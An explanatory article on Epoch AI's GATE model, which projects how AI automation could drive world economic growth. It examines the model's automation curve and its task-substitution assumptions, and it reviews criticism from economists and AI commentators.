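# Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation: its reception and its critics

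## What the GATE model is and who responded to it

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a mathematical model of how artificial intelligence might affect world economic growth. Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, released it in March 2025. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment in AI and the resulting progress instead of taking them as fixed assumptions. Its central result, using Epoch's preset values, is that gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grows by 23% in 2027. Gross world product has recently grown by about 3% a year, and it stood at about 110 trillion dollars at the model's start.

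Most of Epoch AI's work is measurement. For November 2026, its *Our latest work* lists a count of the AI chips Broadcom shipped in one quarter and an update to the method behind an index of AI capabilities. GATE is a model of economic growth that incorporates several years of such research, including work on the pace of improvement in algorithms and the physical limits of computer chips.

Epoch posted the GATE technical paper on 6 March 2025 and revised it on 12 March. On 21 March it published a blog post, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), and an interactive version of the model that lets anyone change the assumptions and see how the simulated economy responds. A week later Ege Erdil discussed the model in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?* (2025). According to Epoch's credits for the interactive version, Erdil started the project and built the early prototype.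 Tamay Besiroglu coordinated the work. Andrei Potlogea, an economics lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economic side, and Anson Ho helped set the parameter values and gathered outside comments.

### The feedback loop and the three modules

Epoch describes GATE as an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. In that field, these models link a model of how the economy produces emissions to a model of how the atmosphere responds, with results from each feeding into the other. GATE links AI engineering and economic growth in the same way.

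GATE models AI automation as a loop. Investors spend money on computing power, which developers use to build AI systems that can do a wider range of work and to run them in large numbers. The systems take over tasks from people, who move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, and the economy produces more. Part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Suppose one round of spending yields a system that can keep accounts. Bookkeepers move to other work, bookkeeping comes to cost little more than the chips and electricity it uses, and some of the gain goes into the next round of data centres. Bookkeeping is an arbitrary example, because the model ranks tasks from easy to hard without specifying where any real task falls.

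The loop can run fast because computing power, unlike the human workforce, can multiply within a few years. By default, GATE has the human workforce growing 0.25% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) say the main lesson of earlier research on very fast growth is that AI labour is much easier to accumulate than human labour, and that growth in the combined workforce drives the acceleration.

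Three modules carry out the steps. The compute module covers what the money buys, measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. Investment can fund more chips, research on better chips, or research on better algorithms, which get more useful work out of each operation. The model therefore tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in AI algorithms, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms counts the same as doubling the physical computing. Expanding equipment quickly costs more than expanding it slowly, since factories and supply chains take time to build. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost, and GATE makes it steep for chips.

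The automation module turns effective compute into work. It splits compute between training, which creates an AI system once, and inference, which runs the system each time it does work. More training compute raises the automated share, the fraction of the economy's work tasks that AI is able to do, whether or not it is doing them yet. More inference compute per task also raises it, because a system that reasons for longer can manage harder tasks. Epoch AI states these quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they are so large. In Epoch's documentation, the automated share starts at about 10% and reaches 100% once training has used enough effective compute. Epoch calls AI at that point artificial general intelligence (AGI).

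The production module adds AI workers to human workers and combines the total with buildings, machines and other capital to calculate gross world product. Tasks in the model depend on one another, just as a faster cook is little help to a restaurant if nobody can carry the plates. The substitution parameter, rho, sets how far plenty in one task can make up for scarcity in another; the further it is below zero, the tighter the bottleneck. Epoch's preset value is −0.65. The model uses this parameter to represent the Baumol effect, the tendency of slowly improving activities to take a growing share of spending and so hold back overall growth. Total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital do not explain, stays constant. Economists usually read it as the general level of technology, so AI in GATE adds workers but does not improve technology outside computing.

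In GATE, a social planner, an imaginary single decision-maker, divides world output between consumption and investment to maximise welfare over time. The planner has perfect foresight, meaning it knows the whole future course of automation. This amounts to rational expectations without uncertainty. Spending on AI can surge in the first simulated year, long before AI produces much, because the planner already knows what the spending will lead to.

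The default run uses Epoch's preset values, with all three optional add-ons switched off. The first add-on makes investors uncertain about how much of the world's work AI will ever be able to do. The second, the research wedge, makes the planner undervalue research, on the reasoning that a firm that pays for a discovery does not capture all its benefits. The third prevents workers from changing tasks, whereas in the default run they can move freely out of automated work.

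### The growth figures

In its release post, Epoch AI put growth during the period of automation at 2 to 20 times the historical rate of about 3%, or 6% to 60% a year, with the gains arriving over roughly a decade. The world economy would double in about twelve years at 6% growth and in about a year and a half at 60%. Epoch AI also reported that even under cautious assumptions about research, the simulated world had enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. That result depends on the post's explicit assumption that every task becomes automatable with enough computing and innovation.

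In its announcement on the social network X, Epoch summarized all this in one number, 30% annual growth. Writers on the subject use the same number as the threshold for explosive growth in gross world product. At 30% a year, the economy would double in about two years and eight months.

The 23% growth figure for 2027 comes from Potlogea and Ho, who also relate growth to the automated share of tasks. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks, while explosive growth requires an automated share of roughly 50 to 70%. Together, these figures imply that AI would be able to do about 30% of the world's work in 2027, up from 10% at the start of 2025. Growth of 23% on 110 trillion dollars would add about 25 trillion, compared with a little over 3 trillion in a normal year.

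Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth at or near full automation, a common result in models of this kind, but they were surprised by how early the acceleration began. Switching on all three add-ons slows the acceleration, but growth still reaches 12% a year when the automated share is 40%, about the peak rate of the fast-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth also still becomes explosive around full automation.

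### The respondents

The published response to GATE consists of two reviews that Epoch posted on its own site, a long podcast episode, a blog post with a comment thread, and an essay by two of the developers. None of these went through peer review at a journal, and web searches turn up no peer-reviewed critique of greater length. Some respondents find the model far too aggressive and others far too cautious.

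Epoch asked its reviewers a set list of questions, including whether they would recommend publication. The economist Ben Golub answered "Yes, definitely", and thought that a general-interest economics journal or a leading macroeconomics journal might take the paper. He especially liked that the compute module distinguishes better chips, which help only the equipment that firms install from then on, from better software, which improves every chip already in place. He knew of no earlier economic model that captured this difference. He disagreed outright only with Epoch's description of labour as accumulating. Firms start and stop copies of an AI system as they need them, so in his view it is algorithms and chips that accumulate. He offered his other criticisms as next steps, including that rho should not stay fixed while AI changes. He also felt the paper lacked a single clear idea that he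 could explain to a colleague on the way to the car park.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher in AI safety, wrote the other review and criticized the model from the opposite direction. He thought it improved on its predecessors in modeling how money earned from automation turns into new chip factories. But he judged its assumptions "fatal" for the questions he considered most important, those about AI that speeds up AI research, because the assumptions in effect leave out AI that works faster or better than people. He also tried the interactive version and found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the course of events he thought most likely. He presented the review as a quick reading. He spent about three hours on it, skimmed some sections, and several times could not tell whether the model left something out or he had missed it.

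The longest outside discussion is by two economists, Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin, both digital fellows at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, as Krass describes them in *Economics and AI Meet on 'Justified Posteriors' Podcast*. On their podcast, they state their beliefs before and after discussing a paper. In the May 2025 episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of growth on that scale in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and the paper barely changed their estimate. Benzell then entered the most pessimistic values that the interactive version would accept and still got growth of 10% in 2030. He considered this a fault because he thought a model of this kind should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. Both hosts thought that very powerful AI might well arrive through scaling alone, but they doubted that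 it could raise measured output so much, so soon, in an economy full of houses, mines and clinical trials. They still valued GATE as a bridge between technologists and economists, since it makes each side write down its assumptions. Benzell was not a complete outsider, because he had commented on the model while Epoch was building it, though Epoch took up only part of his advice.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes about AI, gave GATE a few paragraphs in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a post mostly about an interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He finds very high growth highly plausible as long as people keep control of AI and its capabilities keep improving. He worries that the model ignores regulatory, legal and social friction, and so does not address sceptics' real objections. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a main topic, were divided over the model. One long comment argued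 that GATE rules out the most important kind of Baumol effect by construction, because its consumers have only one good to buy. Another commenter thought that the model understated what AI would do over the next decade or two.

In their essay of 20 June 2025, Potlogea and Ho agree with the critics about the most quoted number. They consider growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and call the default run's early growth far too aggressive to be plausible. So nobody in this debate defends the figure as a forecast. The developers make the looser claim that growth accelerates under so many different assumptions that economists should stop treating explosive growth as nearly impossible and enthusiasts should stop treating it as certain.

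They add that criticism has come from both directions, and count this among the reasons to give the simulations some weight. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the critics object to different parts of the model. Benzell and Fradkin object mainly to the steps from computing power to automated work and from automated work to output, while Greenblatt objects mainly to the treatment of AI research, which belongs to the compute module. If both are right, AI could improve faster than GATE allows while the economy absorbs it more slowly, and those two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

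## How the model turns computing power into automated work

GATE uses a single curve to determine what AI can do, relating the effective compute behind the largest AI system to the share of tasks that are automated. The 23% growth figure for 2027 depends on how soon the simulated economy reaches the point where this curve begins to rise.

### The automation curve

Epoch AI builds the curve from two flat stretches joined by a ramp. At low levels of effective compute, the automated share stays at 10%, the portion of the world's work that Epoch counts as automated already. Beyond a threshold it climbs in a straight line to 100%, where it stays. The line is straight on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points. Along the ramp, equation 13 of the technical paper amounts to:

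automated share = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log A) / (log T − log A)

Here C is the effective compute of the largest system, s is the initial automated share, A is the level at which new automation begins, and T is the level at which AI can do everything. Users choose s and T directly, and choose A through a number called the FLOP gap.

The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP. Epoch took it from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used the human brain and evolution as reference points, which give very different estimates. By Cotra's estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, less than the largest training run had already used when GATE's simulation begins. Evolution took vastly more. Epoch calls its default highly uncertain and lets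 users pick anything from 10^33 to 10^41, a range based on Cotra's own distribution. Epoch also applies the figure to a more demanding standard than Cotra did, because GATE uses it for AI that can do every task in the economy, including physical ones.

The FLOP gap sets how much computing must grow between the first new automation and full automation. The idea comes from Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model of AI takeoff was GATE's predecessor. Epoch expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run at the start and T. If the fraction is zero, nothing new becomes automatable until AI can do everything, and if it is one, the automated share starts rising with any increase in computing.

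Epoch sets the default at 0.55 and admits that the evidence for it is weak. Some forecasters expect AI to become able to do a substantial amount of work over the next decade. On current trends, training compute would grow by about five orders of magnitude in that time, to roughly 10^30.5 FLOP. A ramp that starts there covers about 0.55 of the distance.

Benzell, on *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, called the initial automated share of 10% a favourite among the paper's "funny numbers" and said he had no idea where it came from. Epoch gives sources in an appendix, but they are thin. World spending on computing had reached about 0.1% of output by the 2000s, and GATE's equations imply an automated share of 10% at that level of spending. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also found that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017,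 but their figure covers automation in general. A footnote in the GATE paper explains the number differently, as the share that makes the model's spending on compute match today's. Epoch also had a practical reason to start above zero, because otherwise computing power for running AI would be worthless at the start of the simulation. Changing the initial share to 5% or 20%, the limits Epoch allows, has little effect on the ramp, altering its slope by less than two percentage points per order of magnitude.

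### Stretching a trained system

GATE starts with a largest training run of 5×10^25 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. That is about 10.8 orders of magnitude short of full automation. Automation rises only over the last 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude. New automation therefore begins near 10^30.6 FLOP, and each further order of magnitude adds about 15 percentage points. If training were the only input, the largest run would have to grow about 70,000-fold before AI could automate anything new.

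Extra inference compute brings automation sooner. A chess program that searches further ahead plays better without any more training, and a language model can write many candidate answers and keep the best one. In GATE, two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute have the same effect as one order of magnitude of extra training compute. Epoch caps the extra inference at five orders of magnitude, so it can substitute for at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of extra training, a factor of about 300.

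With the full stretch, new automation begins once the training run has grown 230-fold. Greenblatt asked in his review whether including inference made any difference to the model. On the default settings it makes a large one, as this calculation from Epoch's preset values shows:

| Largest training run (effective FLOP) | Growth from the start | With full inference stretch | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
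| 5×10^25 | none | 10^28.2 | 10% |
| 10^28.1 | 230-fold | 10^30.6 | 10%, ramp begins |
| 10^29 | 2,000-fold | 10^31.5 | 24% |
| 10^30 | 20,000-fold | 10^32.5 | 39% |
| 10^32 | 2 million-fold | 10^34.5 | 70% |
| 10^34 | 200 million-fold | 10^36.5 | 100% |

Epoch AI bases its estimate of the room for extra inference on a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which put it at two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task. Epoch takes four as a middle value. It adds one more because developers can also train a system for longer than usual to reduce the computing power needed to run it, and GATE measures the extra inference from that minimum. It applies the total of five to every task in the economy. This seems generous, because Epoch notes that combining many attempts works especially well when a computer can check the answers, and much of the world's work can't be checked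 that way.

The stretch is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the FLOP gap. Epoch placed the start of the ramp at the level training compute would reach after a decade of ordinary growth. But the curve takes stretched compute as its input, and the stretch covers about half of that distance on the first day. At the same growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, the simulated economy would reach the ramp in under five years.

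### Counting digital workers

The curve gives the range of tasks AI can do. Epoch works out how much of each task AI does by counting digital workers. The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power needed to match one human worker.

Epoch estimates this requirement for the easiest and hardest tasks. For the easiest, it uses character recognition, one of the first jobs that computers took over. A neural network from 1994 needed roughly a million operations to read a character. At twenty characters a second, that comes to somewhat under 10^15 FLOP a year, which Epoch rounds up. For the hardest, Epoch starts from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, or about 3×10^22 a year. It raises this to 10^24 because brains are efficient. Between the easiest and hardest tasks, the requirement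 increases evenly in orders of magnitude.

Nvidia's H100, the chip Epoch uses as its benchmark, performs about 3×10^22 FLOP a year. Before any improvement in algorithms, one H100 could therefore match 30 million people at the easiest task, while matching one person at the hardest task would take about 30 H100s.

Those figures are minimums. When a task is within reach only because of extra inference, each digital worker needs more computing power, up to 100,000 times the minimum. For a task harder than 30% of the world's work, one digital worker needs between one and two H100s running all year when AI first becomes able to do it. Once the largest training run has grown by another 2.5 orders of magnitude, the extra inference is no longer needed, and a single H100 supports about 60,000 digital workers. In GATE, AI labour for each new kind of work therefore takes a lot of computing power at first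 and much less as training continues.

Benzell and Fradkin criticized most of this module but liked the digital-worker count. In their discussion, they seemed to consider it perhaps the most sophisticated version of the idea so far. They seemed to find its measurements reasonable for current AI but had some doubt about extending them into the future.

In his review for Epoch AI, Golub asked Epoch to explain more clearly why a larger model should need less inference per task, or to cite references for the claim. The claim seems at odds with prices, since developers generally charge the most per token (the small unit of text that language models process) for their largest models. Golub guessed that Epoch meant a larger model solves problems more directly, so it needs fewer operations even though each one costs more. He also wondered whether high prices partly reflect developers recovering their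 training costs.

The published paper answers only part of Golub's question. Its equation specifies how quickly the inference penalty shrinks as training grows, and the 2023 analysis supports that rate. However, the equation does not make larger models more expensive to run on easy tasks, which Golub had also asked about. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that smaller models might sometimes do simple tasks more cheaply, but it assumes that the newest systems do every task and expects this assumption to change the results very little.

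### How the simulation reaches the ramp so quickly

In the default run, AI can do about 30% of the world's work in 2027. By the formula above, that takes a training run nearly 5,000 times larger than the one at the start of 2025. Epoch's starting values account for most of this increase, which would otherwise look impossible in two or three years.

The simulation begins with 10^28 FLOP a year of computing power for running AI systems, 200 times the amount used in the largest training run. The social planner can move almost all of this into training, because the work that AI can already do requires so little. Matching the effort of the whole human workforce on the easiest tenth of tasks would take a little over 10^24 FLOP a year, about a hundredth of one percent of the supply. If the planner spent the first year training on the existing chips, the stretched system would reach 10^30.5, just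 short of the ramp, without any new chips or better algorithms. These would then have to supply only a further factor of 24 to reach the 2027 figure.

Epoch allowed for some of this. The estimates it consulted put the world's total computing power at around 10^29 FLOP a year or more, and it cut the figure to a tenth because not all of it could go to AI training. But real chips belong to many companies with customers to serve, and no one can commit them all to a single project.

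Benzell similarly objected that GATE adds up all training compute as though the world were working on one continuous run, whereas competing laboratories repeat each other's work. He would divide the training figures by five, for five leading laboratories, though he conceded that this might delay events by only a year. Dividing by five lowers the figures by 0.7 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about ten percentage points of automation on the ramp. Epoch AI defends the single run as a harmless simplification. It argues that most training compute already goes into a handful of runs, and that because training compute grows exponentially, the newest additions always make up most of the total.

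### Whether the curve has the right shape

Benzell and Fradkin object that Epoch gives almost no justification for the relationship between computing power and automated tasks. They mistakenly call the curve a sigmoid, or S-curve, but the paper specifies a straight ramp with a corner at each end. An S-curve would rise slowly at first and flatten gradually at the top, where the remaining tasks are especially hard to automate. On Epoch's ramp, the last 15 percentage points require a tenfold increase in effective compute, the same as the first 15. If the last tasks are in fact the hardest to automate, the ramp underestimates the compute they require. Those tasks matter a great deal when every task depends on the others.

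Epoch AI defends its approach mainly by arguing that computing power has predicted AI progress better than almost anything else. It cites scaling laws, simple formulas that predict an AI system's performance from its size and the amount of its training data. It also cites a 1976 calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the machines then used for computer vision needed about 1.6 million times more computing power to equal the part of the brain that handles sight. At the historical rate of improvement in chips, closing that gap would take about forty years, and computers did become good at vision around 2016.

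This is decent evidence that more computing power brings more capable AI. It does not show that each tenfold increase automates an equal share of the economy, because scaling laws describe results such as how well a model predicts text, and nobody has established how those results translate into shares of the world's work. Epoch says it chose the ramp for simplicity and that the framework could accommodate any other function. Benzell and Fradkin are therefore right about the shape, although they misnamed it.

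Fradkin's other doubt was whether anyone would find the right algorithm by the time the computing power existed. He was willing to believe that 10^41 FLOP would be enough for full automation, but thought researchers might need years to work out how to get a system to reason in the right way, even if that took no fundamental breakthrough. Benzell recalled putting the chance that current AI designs could lead to AGI at about 50%; otherwise, some new paradigm would be needed.

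GATE cannot represent this kind of delay. Better algorithms enter the model only as a multiplier on computing power, so enough chips can always make up for a missing idea. Erdil acknowledged the problem in the Future of Life Institute interview. Epoch estimates the pace of algorithmic progress from fields such as computer vision and language modelling, and he was unsure whether progress towards AI that can do any job is as fast. He pointed out that chess programs improved a great deal in the 1990s without bringing general AI meaningfully closer. He thought language models were a more plausible route, but said that removing the contribution from software would have the same effect as raising the training requirement by many orders of magnitude.

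The technical paper lists further weaknesses in using effective compute as the single index for all AI progress. The index does not distinguish advances that reduce the computing needed for existing abilities from advances that create new ones. Distillation, for example, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, saves a lot of computing but does little to extend what the best systems can do. An improvement may also help a large model much more than a small one. Epoch says AI could reach the automation thresholds earlier or later than the index suggests.

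One of the listed problems could arise in the middle of the default run. Some steps in training have to happen one after another, and chips take time to pass data between them. According to work by Erdil and a co-author that Epoch AI cites, these delays could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. In the default run, full automation takes a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP. Epoch caps the gains from better algorithms at a factor of 10,000, so chips must physically perform at least 10^30 operations. Much of the ramp-up to full automation therefore falls in the range where these delays could limit training, but GATE does not model them.

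The model also leaves out training data. Epoch says this could make its timelines too optimistic, since developers may run out of public text, and data for tasks that involve physical experiments is expensive to collect. It lists data as a possible addition to a future version. The omission strengthens Fradkin's objection, because a shortage of data could also delay an ability until well after the computing power for it is available.

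### Futures without a takeoff

Both hosts tested their doubts in the interactive version of the model. Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap from 55% to 40%, the bottom of Epoch's range. This delayed full automation somewhat and moved the growth surge from 2027 to 2028. The result made him suspicious, because nobody has any idea what the true value is, yet it changes the results.

Another worry is that computing power grows so fast in the simulation that the details of the curve hardly affect the date of the surge. At 40%, the ramp starts near 10^32.2, which takes about forty times as much effective compute as the default, yet this delays the surge by only a year.

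Benzell's pessimistic run used the highest training requirement the tool accepts, 10^41 FLOP, and still produced 10% growth. He first placed that growth ten years away, then looked again and placed it in 2030.

The definition of the FLOP gap helps explain why his pessimism had so little effect. Raising the requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^41 adds 4.5 orders of magnitude to the distance. Because the ramp is a fixed fraction of that distance, 55% of the addition lengthens the ramp, and the point where new automation begins moves by only about two orders of magnitude. A user who thinks full automation is extremely far off therefore still gets a simulation in which partial automation starts fairly soon. Someone who expects both to be far off has to raise the requirement and lower the FLOP gap, and there is a limit to how far each can be changed.

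In the Future of Life Institute interview, Erdil argued that assuming a high enough training requirement can avoid any outcome, so the question is whether such a requirement is believable. He doubted that it could be much above 10^40, because evolution produced the human brain and, by rough estimates, did not use enormously more computation than that. He acknowledged that evolution had advantages, including hundreds of millions of years and constant contact with the real world, but on the whole he expected machine learning to be more efficient. Fradkin, who accepted 10^41 as sufficient, does not dispute this part of the argument.

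The argument from evolution puts an upper limit on how much computing power full automation could need, but it doesn't show whether AI developers will find the right algorithms and data once they have that much. To represent a world where they don't, GATE would need a curve that levels off below 100%, and in the default model every permitted curve goes to 100%. Epoch AI wanted to study the transition to AGI, so it deliberately assumed that the transition eventually happens, as it said in its release post. Some of the limits on users' choices also have a computational purpose. Epoch warns that a FLOP gap outside the recommended range can make automation jumpy or stop it altogether, and that extreme settings can cause the procedure that solves the model to fail.

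The investor-uncertainty add-on may offer a way around this, though Benzell did not mention trying it. It gives investors several possible curves, some of which level off early. The Epoch AI documentation says that the highest level investors consider possible becomes the true limit, so a user could cap the automated share at, say, 80%. But the technical paper says that one of the curves must reach full automation, which would rule out a cap. Even if the tool allows an 80% cap, the cap would probably not prevent a takeoff, since growth in the default run can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks.

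## Whether tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth

In GATE's default run, growth passes 20% a year while people still have to do 70% of the economy's tasks. Most economists would expect those tasks to hold back the rest of the economy, because cheap bookkeeping is of limited use without more nurses and builders. GATE includes this effect, and its strength depends mainly on the substitution parameter, rho, and on how easily people can change tasks.

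### The formula for combining tasks

GATE first works out how much labour each task gets. A task that AI can do gets its human workers plus its digital workers, and every other task gets only people. Equation 26 of the technical paper then combines all the tasks into a single total:

labour input = (average of [labour on each task]^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Epoch AI writes the average as an integral because it treats tasks as a continuous range from easiest to hardest. Since rho is negative, a large amount of labour becomes a small number in this average. At rho's default value of −0.65, a task with one unit of labour contributes 1, a task with a hundred units contributes 0.05, and a task with unlimited labour contributes nothing. Tasks with little labour therefore make up most of the average and largely determine the total. Output rises with labour input to the power 0.65, and with buildings, machines and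 other capital to the power 0.35.

Economists usually describe such a formula by its elasticity of substitution, which here equals 1/(1 − ρ). The default ρ gives an elasticity of about 0.6. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the economy uses only about 0.6% more of it relative to the other, so spending shifts towards the task that has not become cheaper, which is known as the Baumol effect. Users can set ρ anywhere from −5 (an elasticity of 0.17) to −0.2 (0.83). Epoch rules out values of zero and above, so every task remains necessary.

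Epoch illustrates the formula with rho at −0.5. Labour is spread evenly across tasks until a third of them get an unlimited supply. Those tasks then contribute 0 to the average and the rest still contribute 1 each, so the average falls from 1 to 2/3. Raising 2/3 to the power −2 gives 2.25. The paper says that total output would rise to 2.25 times its original level, but in its own equations this is the rise in labour input. With other capital fixed, output would rise by about 69%. The example also keeps workers on their original tasks, whereas in the default run they would move to the remaining tasks.

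### From 10% to 30% of tasks

The same formula gives a rough ceiling for the default run's early growth. The calculation here assumes that AI provides unlimited labour for every task it can do, that people move freely to the other tasks, and that other capital stays fixed.

When the automated share is 10%, the whole workforce is spread over the remaining 90% of tasks. At 30% it is spread over 70%, so each of those tasks has 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, times as many people. Labour input rises by 89% and output by 51%. In general, the gain in output is:

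output after / output before = (0.9 / 0.7)^(0.65 + 0.65/|ρ|)

The first term in the exponent, 0.65, comes from people moving to the remaining tasks. The second comes from AI producing plentiful output in the tasks it does, and only this term depends on rho. When rho is −0.65, the exponent is 1.65. When rho is −5, the tightest bottleneck Epoch permits, the exponent is 0.78 and output rises by 22%.

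These figures are upper limits because AI labour is scarce at first for tasks it has only just become able to do. But if buildings and machines eventually grew in proportion to output instead of staying fixed, the default gain would be 89% rather than 51%.

The 51% gain happens only once. If automation stopped permanently at 30%, growth in GATE would eventually fall to the growth rate of the workforce, because total factor productivity stays constant. But the world economy takes about fourteen years to grow by 51% at the usual 3% a year, while in the default run it does so in two or three years, which is equivalent to 23% or 15% a year respectively. The two-year figure matches the 23% for 2027 partly by luck, since growth in the simulation is uneven and capital also changes. Even with rho at −5, growth would be 10% a year over two years or 7% a year over three.

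On *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin asked whether productivity would rise more when AI becomes able to do the first 20% of tasks or when it goes from 60% to 80%. Both hosts expected the later gains to be larger. Benzell's reason was that extra output funds extra investment, and Fradkin's was that firms gain most when they can automate every step of a process together. GATE's formula also gives larger gains later. Going from 60% to 80% would more than triple output, compared with a 51% gain from 10% to 30%. The hosts disagree with Epoch about whether the early gains are large enough to matter so soon.

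### Workers who cannot change tasks

Much of the early gain depends on workers moving to tasks that AI cannot do. Epoch AI models only two extremes. The default run lets workers move freely, which Epoch calls a relatively aggressive assumption, and the add-on allows no movement, which it calls extremely conservative. Epoch cites studies of labour markets after large shocks, such as competition from Chinese imports, and says they typically find substantial obstacles to moving. It left out the cases in between because the model's planner would then have to plan careers and AI spending together.

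Benzell and Fradkin were not satisfied with either extreme assumption about whether workers can change jobs. Fradkin doubted that gardeners worldwide could move smoothly into food delivery, but he thought it was no better to assume that their labour disappears.

The table applies the formula to both extremes to show how much the result depends on the choice. Each entry is the largest gain in output when the automated share rises from 10% to 30%, with other capital fixed. The figure in brackets is the yearly rate if the gain takes two years.

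| Rho | Elasticity | People move freely | People cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 166% (63%) | 126% (50%) |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 51% (23%) | 29% (13%) |
| −2.33 | 0.30 | 26% (12%) | 7% (4%) |
| −5 | 0.17 | 22% (10%) | 3% (2%) |
| No substitution | 0 | 18% (9%) | 0% (0%) |

If workers can move between tasks, growth is 9% a year even when tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, because each remaining task gets more workers. If workers cannot move but the substitution parameter, rho, stays at its default, growth is 13%. Growth falls to ordinary rates only when workers cannot move and tasks are close complements.

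Over two or three years, that combination seems more realistic than the default run. An accountant can start driving a delivery van within weeks but needs years to become a nurse or an electrician. Over twenty years, far more people can make such moves, and new workers can train for whatever work is left. The assumption that workers move freely is therefore least believable for the years whose projections made GATE famous.

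### Where the default value comes from

Epoch AI derives rho from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), a statistical review that combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and arrived at a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch converts both ends of the range into values of rho and averages them. The average is −0.69, not the −0.65 printed in Epoch's paper, but correcting the error would only lower the 51% gain to 49%.

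The larger problem is that the elasticity Knoblach and colleagues measured describes how easily American producers replace workers with capital, while rho describes how easily one task makes up for another. A farm may easily replace its fruit pickers with a machine, but no amount of picking makes up for a lack of watering.

The relationship between capital-labour substitution and substitution between tasks suggests that GATE understates how much the tasks AI cannot do hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, explain this relationship in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). When labour becomes expensive, an economy can use more of the tasks that machines already do, and it can also give machines tasks that people used to do. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses. Substitution between tasks is only the first, so its elasticity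 must be lower. By this argument, the estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, but Epoch uses a figure from the middle of that range as its best guess.

Other estimates of the upper limit are lower still. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems. Jones and Tonetti adopt 0.3 for substitution between tasks, equivalent to a rho of −2.33. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this decline if cheap computing cannot make up for scarcity elsewhere.

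Epoch also uses the review inconsistently. Knoblach and colleagues reject an elasticity of one between capital and labour, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, but GATE assumes that value when it combines labour input with capital. The choice makes little difference for small changes. Using 0.6 in that step too would lower the 51% gain only to about 47%.

None of these studies measures substitution between the tasks in GATE, so the value of rho is unknown, but the evidence mostly suggests it is further below zero than the default. The review's range is also for the long run, when firms have had time to reorganise, whereas GATE applies it to changes within two or three years. Economists generally expect substitution to be harder over short periods.

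### One number for every pair of tasks

Benzell had a more basic complaint, which better data on the average elasticity would not resolve. GATE uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks, and he thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could estimate how well hedge-trimming substitutes for driving a bus. Some pairs barely depend on each other; in the hosts' own example, a podcast is enjoyable without a transcript. Other pairs are useless apart, such as washing a customer's hair and then cutting it. Fradkin pointed out that macroeconomists routinely use a single elasticity, though he agreed that this simplification matters a great deal here.

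In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell advised users to set rho as though tasks were very close complements, although he did not think most of them are. He reasoned that a minority of close complements creates the bottlenecks, so an average over all pairs misses what holds the economy back. Following his advice with a rho of −5 lowers the gain in the table from 51% to 22% when people can move.

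His argument is stronger than that figure suggests, because the tasks most likely to become bottlenecks may be ones that people cannot quickly learn to do. If a hospital is short of surgeons, former bookkeepers cannot soon fill the gap. In GATE's default run, they would move into surgery at once and be as productive as anyone else. A more realistic model would let tasks differ in how closely they complement other tasks and in how quickly workers can enter them. Scarce tasks would then restrict output more than any single value of rho can show.

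Fradkin's point about whole processes partly weakens the case that tasks AI cannot do hold back growth. AI could take over every step of a particular production process long before it can do every task in the economy, and that process could then expand without more human labor. Benzell noted that the framework of Acemoglu and Restrepo, which GATE draws on, allows each industry its own elasticity. If GATE did the same, growth might surge in a few industries and barely change in others. The effect on world output would depend on how much those few industries could sell and on what else they needed.

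In his review for Epoch AI, Golub credited GATE with taking bottlenecks seriously, unlike many technology leaders. He objected to its fixed rho, citing *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023). For example, he said, AI that does routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but more capable AI might supervise or replace those same staff. He thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if rho changed or varied widely across the economy.

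Epoch AI accepts the criticism in its list of limitations, saying the real patterns are probably much richer and will change over time. In Golub's example, AI first raises the value of human work and later competes with it, so a fixed value of rho could be too pessimistic in one period and too optimistic in another. Users therefore can't infer from his point whether to raise or lower rho.

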